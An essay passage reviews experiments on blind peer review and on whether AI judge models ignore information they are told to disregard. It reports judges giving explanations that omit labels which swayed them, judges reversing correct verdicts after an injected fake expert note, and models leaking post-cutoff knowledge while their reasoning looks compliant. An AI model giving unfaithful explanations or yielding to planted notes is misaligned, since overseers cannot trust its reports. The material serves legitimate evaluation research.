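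The assignment of papers was also a problem. Reviewers at WSDM say which papers they would like to review, and one group could see the authors' names while choosing. These reviewers asked for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9 for the other group) and favoured papers from top universities and companies. They may have ended up with papers they were already keen on. Stelmakh and colleagues argue that the experiment can't establish that WSDM's reviewers were biased, but they don't claim the reviewers were unbiased.

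Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided most of these problems. Her experiment covered all 657 submissions to the 2020 meeting of Cosyne, a neuroscience conference. She randomly assigned each submission four reviewers from the relevant subfields, two who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. She could compare the two sets of scores for each paper directly, without estimating the paper's quality.

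Papers submitted by students scored 0.53 points lower than other papers on a ten-point scale when reviewers saw the names, and 0.18 points lower when they didn't. Hiding the names barely changed students' average score, which was 5.73 with names and 5.74 without. The gap shrank because everyone else's average fell from 6.26 to 5.92. This still helps students, because a conference has a limited number of places. They would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than others with similar characteristics under named review, but only one point less likely under anonymous review. The gap between the top 20 institutions and the rest narrowed by about 30%, though the change was only marginally significant.

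There was a similar pattern at ICLR, a machine learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) found that scores fell for the most prestigious third of authors and didn't change significantly for the rest. Acceptance decisions hardly changed, probably because many of the papers whose scores fell were still good enough to be accepted. The study compared different papers from different years, so it is weaker evidence than the Cosyne experiment. But its results agree with the other studies' finding that reviewers score prestigious authors higher when they see their names, and that hiding the names removes at least part of this advantage. The evidence for double-blind review is strongest for this kind of bias.

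### Who benefits besides the less famous?

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues had reviewers judge 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making, both with and without the authors' names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both conditions.

Two panels that both worked without names would also have disagreed, so the other 60% can't all be attributed to names. When NIPS, a machine learning conference, sent some papers through two parallel committees, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38–64% of the papers the first accepted. At Cosyne, hiding names would have replaced 30% of the papers accepted with names shown, and Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to the quirks of individual reviewers. Pleskac told UKSG (2025), in *Blinded versus unblinded review*, that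 "by far the biggest effect we measured was the variability between reviewers".

Showing reviewers the names had mixed effects. Reviewers who saw them favoured papers with senior coauthors, as the other experiments would suggest, and rated papers with Asian first authors lower than papers with white ones. But they also favoured first authors who were PhD students, the opposite of what happened at Cosyne. Perhaps reviewers in this field like to encourage students. Male first authors scored slightly higher than female ones under both systems, and the difference was larger when names were hidden. But papers with a larger share of male coauthors did worse under anonymous review than under named review.

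Pleskac and colleagues say that double-blind review doesn't solve every problem, because hiding names also stops reviewers from using them to help people the organisers might want to help. They still recommend it because they found that showing names didn't make reviews more consistent or better at predicting a paper's success, so there was little benefit to weigh against the risk of favouritism.

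Other experiments also give conflicting results about who gains from anonymity. In a trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, Rebecca Blank assigned 1,498 papers to named or anonymous review. Anonymity made no significant difference to authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions, but it lowered acceptance rates for those in between, by more than seven percentage points in some groups. This may be because their papers were more often borderline, so a small advantage mattered most. Women's acceptance rate was 3.8 points below men's when reviewers saw the names and one point below when they didn't, but there were too few papers by women to rule out chance.

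Blank also found that authors from abroad did better when reviewers knew who they were. By contrast, in a three-year randomized trial of about 3,700 papers at the journal *Functional Ecology*, authors from wealthy countries and those with better English had an advantage under single-blind review, according to The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024).

Some experiments found no bias for blinding to remove. In one, researchers replaced the names on 48 grant proposals with invented ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a black man or a black woman. The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review* reports that the suggested race and gender made no detectable difference to the reviews. However, all 48 proposals had already won funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Largent and Snodgrass cite evidence that readers rate men's and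 women's work alike when it is excellent but mark women down slightly when it is middling, so a test using only funded proposals may have missed the cases where bias is most likely.

For gender, race and nationality, the effect of hiding names seems to depend on the field and on how its reviewers tend to use that information. An organisation therefore can't assume that double-blind review will help a particular group.

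### Guessing and searching

Removing a name from the title page doesn't always conceal the author. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author if they thought they could identify one. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. When reviewers guessed, they were right 72–85% of the time.

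These figures look less reassuring when counted by paper. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and at least one reviewer correctly identified an author for 44% and 50% of the papers at two of the conferences, and for 25% at the third. Some reviewers may also have known who an author was but left the question blank. In earlier studies of journals, collected by Largent and Snodgrass, blinding succeeded 53–79% of the time.

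At one of the three conferences, reviewers explained how they had guessed who wrote a paper. The most common answer was the paper's topic, with 75 responses. Another 31 mentioned references to earlier work, data or code, and 21 said they had already read a draft or reviewed the paper elsewhere. Stricter rules could remove some of the references, but they can't hide the topic from reviewers who have to judge the paper. This is a case of leakage, and some AI evaluators can also recognise an author from the text.

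A wrong guess could also affect a verdict. PLDI, one of the three conferences, accepted 7% of papers that no reviewer tried to attribute, 22% of those that someone attributed correctly and 25% of those where every guess was wrong. Recognising famous authors doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since papers with only wrong guesses also had a high acceptance rate. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers who like a paper are more likely to think someone well known wrote it.

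Reviewers can also look the paper up. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021, and more than a third said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Many authors also post their papers online before review, and reviewers are slightly more likely to have seen the ones from prestigious institutions, so blinding fails a little more often for authors whose names would help them. Not counting papers they found while reviewing, reviewers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, had already seen 11% of the posted papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of the others.

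Leaks like these make experiments understate the effect of names. If a quarter of the reviewers in the anonymous group know the author and react as reviewers who see the name do, the experiment will measure only three quarters of the true effect. Blinding can still be useful despite leaks. At Cosyne, most of the anonymous reviewers' guesses were wrong, and the effects persisted when Uchida excluded the reviews with correct guesses.

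ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, hid authors' names until reviewers had submitted a first verdict, then revealed the names and let reviewers change it. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, analysed 451 of these reviews, excluding those where a colleague's review might have swayed the reviewer. Reviewers changed their score in only 7.1% of them, and the changes had no significant relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers knew that someone would analyse their changes, which may have made them cautious. Still, the arrangement lets reviewers check for conflicts of interest, or for overlap with the authors' earlier work, after they have given a blinded verdict.

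### Leaving the choice to authors

Enforcing anonymity takes work, so some publishers only invite authors to remove their names. But famous authors have a reason to leave their names on, and if only unknown authors remove theirs, reviewers can infer from a missing name that the author is unknown.

Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2022), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied what happened when IOP Publishing introduced voluntary anonymisation at 57 physical science journals. They used 156,015 submissions and measured prestige by how often other researchers had cited the first author. According to Shah, authors anonymised 22% of papers overall, and the most prestigious authors anonymised 19% of theirs, so a missing name revealed little about who had written the paper.

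The policy raised acceptances of papers by low-prestige authors by 5.6%. Acceptances fell by 4.6% for authors of middling prestige and by a statistically insignificant 2.2% for the most prestigious. The middle group also lost most in Blank's experiment. These changes are averages over everyone in each group, including the large majority who kept their names on, so their size is surprising. The researchers compared journals as the policy spread rather than assigning it randomly, so something else may have contributed.

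A voluntary policy seems better than none where a journal can't enforce anonymity, but few authors use it. At the *Nature* journals, authors anonymised only 12% of papers, and reviewers still see the names on the rest.

### Which verdict is more accurate?

A gap between named and anonymous review doesn't show which verdict was right. Nobody knows whether Smith and Inoua's paper deserved the rejection rate of 23%, 48% or 65%. A name could make a verdict more accurate. Some theoretical computer scientists want to see names because an author's record gives them more confidence in a long proof that they can't fully check. Other people argue that a laboratory's reputation is evidence that it could carry out a difficult experiment.

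Uchida counted citations five years after the Cosyne reviews as an independent standard. Scores from both groups of reviewers predicted citations, and neither group's scores predicted them better. Papers that anonymous review would have chosen were cited about as often as those named review would have chosen, and she could rule out an average loss of more than five citations per paper. Pleskac and colleagues found that both kinds of scores predicted about equally well whether a paper was eventually published.

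Names might still help a conference find good speakers. In her second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers what they expected of each submission. Their answers suggest that reviewers had marked students down in large part because they expected less engaging talks from them. But in the experiment by Pleskac and colleagues, neither the scores nor the authors' characteristics predicted how good the accepted talks were. The reviewers at Cosyne may have been relying on a stereotype, although the two conferences are in different fields and only accepted speakers gave talks.

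There is some evidence that reviewers choose better papers when they can't see authors' names. At ICLR, the papers rejected in the first double-blind year received fewer citations over two years than those rejected the year before, so the conference may have turned away fewer good papers. Sun and colleagues also offer a less favorable explanation. Double-blind reviewers may be harder on papers with unusual ideas, which often take longer to attract citations. The better-designed experiments found no difference, so the claim that double-blind review selects better papers remains unproven.

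Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because the people who cite a paper can see who wrote it. If a famous name attracts citations as well as good reviews, judging quality by citations favours reviewers who saw the names. Reviewers who didn't see the names but do equally well on this measure may then be choosing slightly better papers.

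## Do AI evaluators disregard information when told to?

Telling an AI evaluator to ignore something takes one sentence in a prompt, which is much easier than organising double-blind review. An early experiment suggested that it could also work well. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 short yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or offer a job. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. They combined each decision with nine ages, three genders and five races and put the resulting 9,450 questions to Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic.

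Without further instructions, Claude 2 was more likely to decide in favor of women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to decide in favor of people over 60. Simple additions to the prompt removed most of these differences. One stated that discrimination is illegal, and another told the model to think about how to avoid discrimination before deciding.

These prompts reduced the gap between groups. But Tamkin and colleagues compared each group's average answers, so their results don't show whether individual decisions moved closer to the blinded verdicts. The scenarios were also very short, and anti-bias prompts later failed in more realistic hiring tests.

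### Earlier scores and reviews

Warnings to ignore an earlier score have had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judge models on 20 texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. A model that wasn't among the judges wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional. The judges graded them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking scheme. The second also described the text as a revision. The third added the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. Each judge graded each text 400 times per condition.

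The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge model | Change in average grade | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

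The two increases in the pass rate and the change in the last model's average grade may be due to chance. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Llama model shifted most and the middle one least. Grades for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other three types of text.

The earlier score may not have caused the whole shift, because the third prompt also contained the attempt number and the word "revision". When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, its average grade was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, perhaps because every one of these scores implied that the text had already failed once.

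The researchers then added a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details. They tested it on GPT-4.1 with a single summary.

| Prompt | Grade without earlier score | Grade with earlier score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning did not reduce the shift. It made the judge more lenient in general, raising the grade by about a quarter of a point even when there was nothing to disregard. This happened to offset part of the bias, so comparing only the warned grade of 4.04 with the original blinded grade of 4.25 would make it look as if the warning had removed half of the bias.

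Under the standard prompt, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27 points. The warning removed this effect, as intended, but the presence of an earlier score still lowered the grade.

The same warning worked better on real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. GPT-4.1 had to classify each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The researchers took 219 cases that an older classifier had got right and put a wrong label in the prompt, presented as the earlier verdict. Without the warning, the wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label.

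GPT-4.1 may not have ignored the label completely. Under the warning, it got 163 cases right when it saw no label, but it switched to the wrong label in seven of them once the label appeared. Without the warning, it switched in 17 of 167. Accuracy under the warning stayed the same only because other answers changed from wrong to right. With so few cases, the label's true effect on accuracy under the warning could be anywhere from a loss of five points to a gain of nearly five.

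The older classifier had got another 222 cases wrong. On these, the old label cut the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 11.3% without the warning, and from 29.7% to 22.5% with it. The warning removed only about a third of the loss.

The warning worked better for categories than for grades, possibly because a slight influence can shift a grade but changes a category only if it moves the case across a boundary. It may also be easier for a judge to correct a category, which it can check against a definition, than to decide whether a summary deserves a 4.0 or a 4.5. However, the two tests differ in too many ways to say which explanation is right. One used a single text, the other used cases from a single company, and both tried the warning only on GPT-4.1.

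Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, ran a broader test on newer judges. The judges assessed whether another AI had completed a task, and could use tools to check, for instance by running code or querying a database. Each judge first assessed a case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note in the prompt claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

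Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached their destination, as the task required, but still failed the work because of the supposed expert. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues then added one line to the prompt, warning that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. Assuming no verdict would have changed without the note, the line removed 72% of the note's effect, compared with 44% for the mock jurors who had to disregard the illegally recorded phone call. Requiring the judge to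 cite specific evidence for each conclusion reduced the share only to 16%. But the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against an unforeseen cue.

The line also had a cost. Because the note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, it was true whenever that verdict had been wrong. Without the line, the note corrected 30% of wrong verdicts, and with it only 12%. Suppose that a judge is right in a share $a$ of cases before it sees the note. The line then saves $0.13a$ of all verdicts and gives up $0.18(1-a)$, so it improves accuracy only if

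$$a > \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.13} \approx 0.58.$$

A judge that is right less than 58% of the time would be more accurate without the line, at least with notes like these. But accuracy isn't the only concern when a second verdict is meant to check the first. Only about a third of the corrections came from the judge investigating better.

### Knowledge from training

In all of these experiments, researchers could have deleted the earlier verdict from the prompt, but they can't delete what a model learned in training that way. To test forecasting on past events, they have sometimes told models to ignore what they know about later events instead. Li and colleagues found that telling models to use nothing from after 2022 closed only about half of the gap between pretended and real ignorance.

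The researchers used 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 were settled before any model's training data ended, and the other 276 after every model's had ended. Each model gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen, which the researchers scored by its squared error, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

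The comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 suggested that the later questions weren't simply harder, and two further checks support this. Each model's errors jumped where its own training data ended, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and in January 2025 for DeepSeek. Human forecasters on Metaculus also did about equally well on the older and newer questions, with average squared errors of 0.232 and 0.243 in their early predictions.

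Models trained to reason at length before answering were worse at pretending not to know. The remaining gap in squared error was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. When the researchers asked all the models to reason step by step, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet nearly all the written reasoning looked compliant, and 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the others' didn't mention anything after the cutoff date.

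Some failures were easy to spot. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with certainty that one would, and listed the parliaments that had approved it. Others can't be identified from a single answer. A Gemini model gave only a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, giving the reason that wars rarely end so quickly. A careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing, so this kind of leaked knowledge is visible only in the average over many questions.

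This kind of instruction works better when the question is directly about the forbidden fact. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This succeeded for about 82.5% of questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is, and for about 70% of words that were new or had changed their meaning, such as "TikTok". It succeeded for only 19.2% of questions where the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet begun.

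Better wording helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their cutoff date in a short sentence and then briefly recall relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4% on a selection of the same indirect questions. These figures aren't comparable with the 19.2%, because the selection included only questions that every model could answer correctly without a cutoff. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered the share to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads models to recall events from after the cutoff.

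In another test from the same paper, Llama 3.3 70B was asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with a cutoff date in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The correct answer was always no. The model answered correctly 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% of the time when it first restated the date and recalled relevant facts. Without a cutoff, it could give the right year for all 900 events, so the errors came from failing to set that knowledge aside.

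However, a model can pass these tests without responding much like one that lacks the information. If a question has two possible answers, the model can use its knowledge of the true one to pick the other. This doesn't work in the forecasting study, where the model has to be as uncertain as someone who doesn't know the answer. That study is therefore the more relevant test of how a model would have judged a case without the information.

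### The judge's own beliefs

Sometimes a judge has to disregard its own opinion. A teacher marking a persuasive essay, for example, should be able to give a good grade to a well-argued case for a conclusion she rejects. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They built a collection of 27,756 arguments for and against various claims, and had 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were.

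Some of the arguments were bare assertions. The sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness, but the same sentence with "cannot" instead of "can" got 6. Human raters gave both sentences a 1. Across the models, the average gap between such pairs reached 3.4 points.

The researchers tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and telling the judge to be independent made it worse in 35–43% of the conditions. In 88% of the failures the researchers analysed, the judge acknowledged in its written reasoning that the argument had no evidence, but gave it a high score anyway. In most of the others, the judge vaguely credited the argument with a scientific consensus that the argument hadn't mentioned.

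The judges may have been right to favor true claims, if true claims really are more persuasive. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on about a thousand documents that praised him. The model's score for the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, between about one and two points. But because there are no facts about Anvik, the model's beliefs alone must have changed the scores.

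The bias also affected the judging of essays and debates. Several models gave well-written essays lower marks when the conclusion conflicted with the model's own opinion, and favoured the debater defending the true side even when the two speeches had the same structure. Blinding can't easily fix this, because the claim that triggers the bias is part of the argument the judge has to rate.

### What explanations leave out

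A judge's explanation is not a reliable way to check whether it followed an instruction, because judges often don't mention what influenced them. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, for instance that an expert had written one or that it dated from 1950.

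When the first of two factual answers carried the date 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the researchers swapped the dates, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. It also preferred texts with a human label to those with an AI label, and on the factual questions an expert label had a stronger effect than a human one. Neither of the two models tested mentioned a label in any of its explanations, and both justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

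*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some of the effects were large. Swapping the labels "educated" and "uneducated" changed how often Qwen3-235B chose the first story by 74 percentage points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and none of its explanations mentioned them.

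Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect, perhaps because developers train models specifically to avoid these biases. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for the factual answers, even though swapping the labels on those answers changed its choices by only three points. Mentions of a label in a model's explanations therefore don't reliably show whether the label affected its choices.

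Neither study told the judges to ignore the labels, so judges that used them weren't disobeying an instruction. The prompts also asked only for a brief reason, which left little room to discuss a label. And a date can be relevant to a factual answer, since science from 1950 may be out of date. But if judges don't mention such influences even when they are free to, an explanation that omits forbidden information can't show that the judge disregarded it.

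Explanations can still reveal that an instruction failed. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's overturned verdicts and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the panel found that the judge had investigated properly, stated the correct conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. The less capable judges more often made up evidence or stopped investigating too early.

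### Does reasoning help?

Some results suggest that judges should reason more. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, with its written reasoning switched on and off. They added irrelevant cues to its prompts, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. In other tests, they swapped the order of the answers or made the worse one longer. On average, the model's verdicts were consistent about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without.

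The benefit depended on the task. With the claim about the 90%, consistency rose from 84% to 96% on reasoning problems but only from 92% to 93% on ordinary chat. Gao and colleagues also found a large benefit on their indirect questions, such as the one about the Olympics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of them, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length.

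Other results suggest the opposite. When Kapetanovic and colleagues made GPT-4.1 analyse the summary criterion by criterion before grading it, the earlier score lowered its grade by 0.63 points instead of 0.43. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the effect of the judge's beliefs in 40% of the conditions that Zahraei and colleagues tested. In the experiment with the expert's note, the Claude judges were more likely to change a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer, though this may be because difficult cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

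A possible explanation is that reasoning helps when it produces a definite answer that the judge can compare with the cue. A judge that has solved a maths problem, for example, has little reason to rely on a poll about the solution. When a verdict is a matter of degree, such as how persuasive an essay is, reasoning may instead give the judge more chances to justify what it already favours. This can't be a full explanation, because the judge that counted 200 rows in the database also had a definite answer and abandoned it.

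### Training judges to resist

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, argue that instructions fail because models have learned in training that following cues such as expert opinion helps. To counter this, they trained models on questions where following the cue doesn't help, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. Each question came with a claim about what most people would choose, and this claim was right exactly half the time.

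Every correct answer earned the model a reward. When the claim was wrong, the model also received a bonus for answering correctly and a penalty for following the claim. When the claim was right, it received a penalty for a wrong answer but no bonus for agreeing with the claim. This scheme was meant to make the model's answers match its blinded verdicts.

The balance between right and wrong claims in the training data mattered. A model trained only on wrong claims learned to reject the majority's answer instead of ignoring it. When the majority was right, the share of the model's answers that stayed the same fell from 90% to 71%. Some mock jurors overcorrected in a similar way.

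Balanced training raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on questions with a misleading majority claim from 70.1% to 83.3%. The larger Qwen3 14B reached only 75.2% without the training. A prompt that told the 4B model to resist bias lowered its accuracy to 64.9%, although a similar prompt helped a smaller model.

Wang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. It worked almost as well for the 4B model, with 80.5%, but it cut the smaller model's accuracy from 84% to 52% when there was no misleading claim. In a sample of explanations from fine-tuned models, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% drew on knowledge of the subject, compared with 87% after reinforcement learning.

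The training carried over to some cues that the model hadn't seen before. Accuracy with irrelevant distractions rose from 45.9% to 85.0%, but accuracy with false appeals to authority rose only from 73.1% to 75.6%. The model's tendency to prefer whichever answer came first didn't weaken. Misleading majority claims, the kind of cue used in training, still changed one answer in five, down from more than one in three. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether such training would help a large judge model that grades summaries or essays.

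## What happens inside a model that is told to ignore something?

Training a judge to resist a cue changes the model itself, whereas an instruction only changes what the model reads.

A language model connects the parts of a prompt through components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives weight to some earlier tokens and copies information from them. If a prompt contains an earlier grade of 3, the model can use it when computing every later token, including those in its reasoning and its new grade. An instruction that comes after the 3 can't change what the model has already computed for that token, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The instruction can only affect how the model uses the information in later tokens. An instruction such as "ignore the earlier grade of 3" also repeats the 3 in the prompt.

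Words in a prompt affect the output even when they have nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, asked five models questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. They put another statement or a single random word, such as "Promotion", before each question. The words they added became more likely as answers. Most of these words started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt could multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, but true ones can also mislead. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) gives a case where an earlier fact about Tokyo competes with the correct answer, Beijing. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect extends to the opinions a model expresses.

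An instruction to ignore something therefore raises two questions: whether the model still represents the information, and whether the information still changes the verdict. If the information changes the verdict, the model must have represented it in some form. But a model can also represent the information without changing its verdict. For example, a probe might read the 3 perfectly from the activations of a judge that gives the same verdict it would give if blinded. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) suggests how this could happen. In many models, a single direction seems to govern whether an answer follows the prompt or what the model learned in training, so text can be available to the model without being used.

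### Is the information still represented?

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tests whether banning a concept removes it from a model's activations. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe on sentences that contained the concept ("The white bear walked across the frozen landscape") and similar ones that didn't.

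They then applied the probes to writing tasks, each in five versions. One version asked only for a description of an arctic environment. The others added a request to include a white bear, a ban on mentioning it, a ban on mentioning a large white mammal living in arctic regions, or a ban on mentioning flowers.

A probe's score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the concept is easier to read. The table gives average scores at the words associated with the concept.

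| Layer | Concept absent | Concept banned | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Overall, concepts were most readable when the prompt requested them, less readable when it banned them, and far less readable when it didn't mention them. In these layers, banned concepts scored at most 0.07 lower than requested ones, and unmentioned concepts scored more than 0.5 lower.

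This is weaker than the rebound effect that Wegner's white bear experiment found in people. The equivalent in a model would be a banned concept that is easier to detect inside the model than a requested one, and Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find that. One large exception was at the last token of the prompt in layer 3, where banned concepts scored 0.67 and requested ones 0.37. But the bans ended with the concept ("Do not mention white bear") and the requests ended with "in the description", so the concept was closer to the last token in the bans.

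Much of the main result follows from the words being in the prompt, since a probe would be expected to detect a white bear in a prompt that contains the words "white bear". The gap between banned and absent concepts was already 0.58 at layer 0, which appears to be the model's starting representation of each word, before any attention head has acted. The gap was 0.59 in the last layer.

Banning a description partly addresses this objection, because the prompt never names the concept. Averaged over the whole prompt and all layers, concepts banned this way scored 0.55 in Llama, 0.46 in Mistral-7B and 0.54 in Gemma-7B-IT, while absent concepts scored between 0.09 and 0.14. High scores therefore didn't require the exact name. However, "large", "white", "mammal" and "arctic" together are also a strong clue, and in Mistral the gap was widest at layer 0, where the model hasn't yet combined the words.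 A better control would include the same words without requesting or banning the concept.

An experiment at Anthropic avoids part of this problem by looking for a concept in unrelated text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on that sentence aligned with a vector for the word, using vectors for other words as a baseline.

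Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most represented it above the baseline in both cases. The difference typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank near the end, and it tended to be larger in older, less capable models. When told not to think about the word, the Claude 3 models still represented it detectably in the final layer, while in Opus 4.1, the newest model tested, the representation had fallen to the baseline by then.

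The models were responding to the instruction. Both prompts contain the word, so its presence can't explain the difference between them. The word "don't" can't fully explain it either, because the difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt merely remarked that the writer did or didn't often think about aquariums. The comparison doesn't show whether "don't think" weakened the representation or "think" strengthened it.

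The result for Opus 4.1 suggests that a model can represent a word in its activations without the word affecting what it writes. This may not hold for judging, because an earlier grade is directly relevant to the next one, while aquariums are irrelevant to the sentence the model was writing. A low earlier grade could reduce the model's estimate of an answer's quality in a middle layer and then fade. The new grade would then be lower even though the old grade no longer showed up in the final layer.

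### Does the information still affect the output?

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how close in meaning the model's texts were to the banned concept. A ban brought the texts slightly closer to the concept than not mentioning it did, but the shift was only a tenth as large as when the prompt requested the concept. Texts written under an unrelated ban, such as the one on flowers, were closer still, so the small shift may come from having any ban in the prompt. The comparison with unrelated bans isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers left out texts that broke the ban on the concept, while 12% of the texts under the unrelated ban named the concept.

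Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, provides clearer evidence about when a ban changes the output. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. If $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the ban, the probability that the model used it anyway was roughly

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.95 - 2.76P_0}}.$$

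This rises from 5% for a word the model would never have used to about 45% for one it would certainly have used.

Banning a word by name made the word more likely in 27% of the cases where the model broke the ban and in 13% of those where it complied. In most failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not enough to prevent its use.

Attention to the forbidden word didn't predict failure. The model gave the word more attention than it gave "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Failures and successes separated only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Among words with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the final probability under the ban averaged 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

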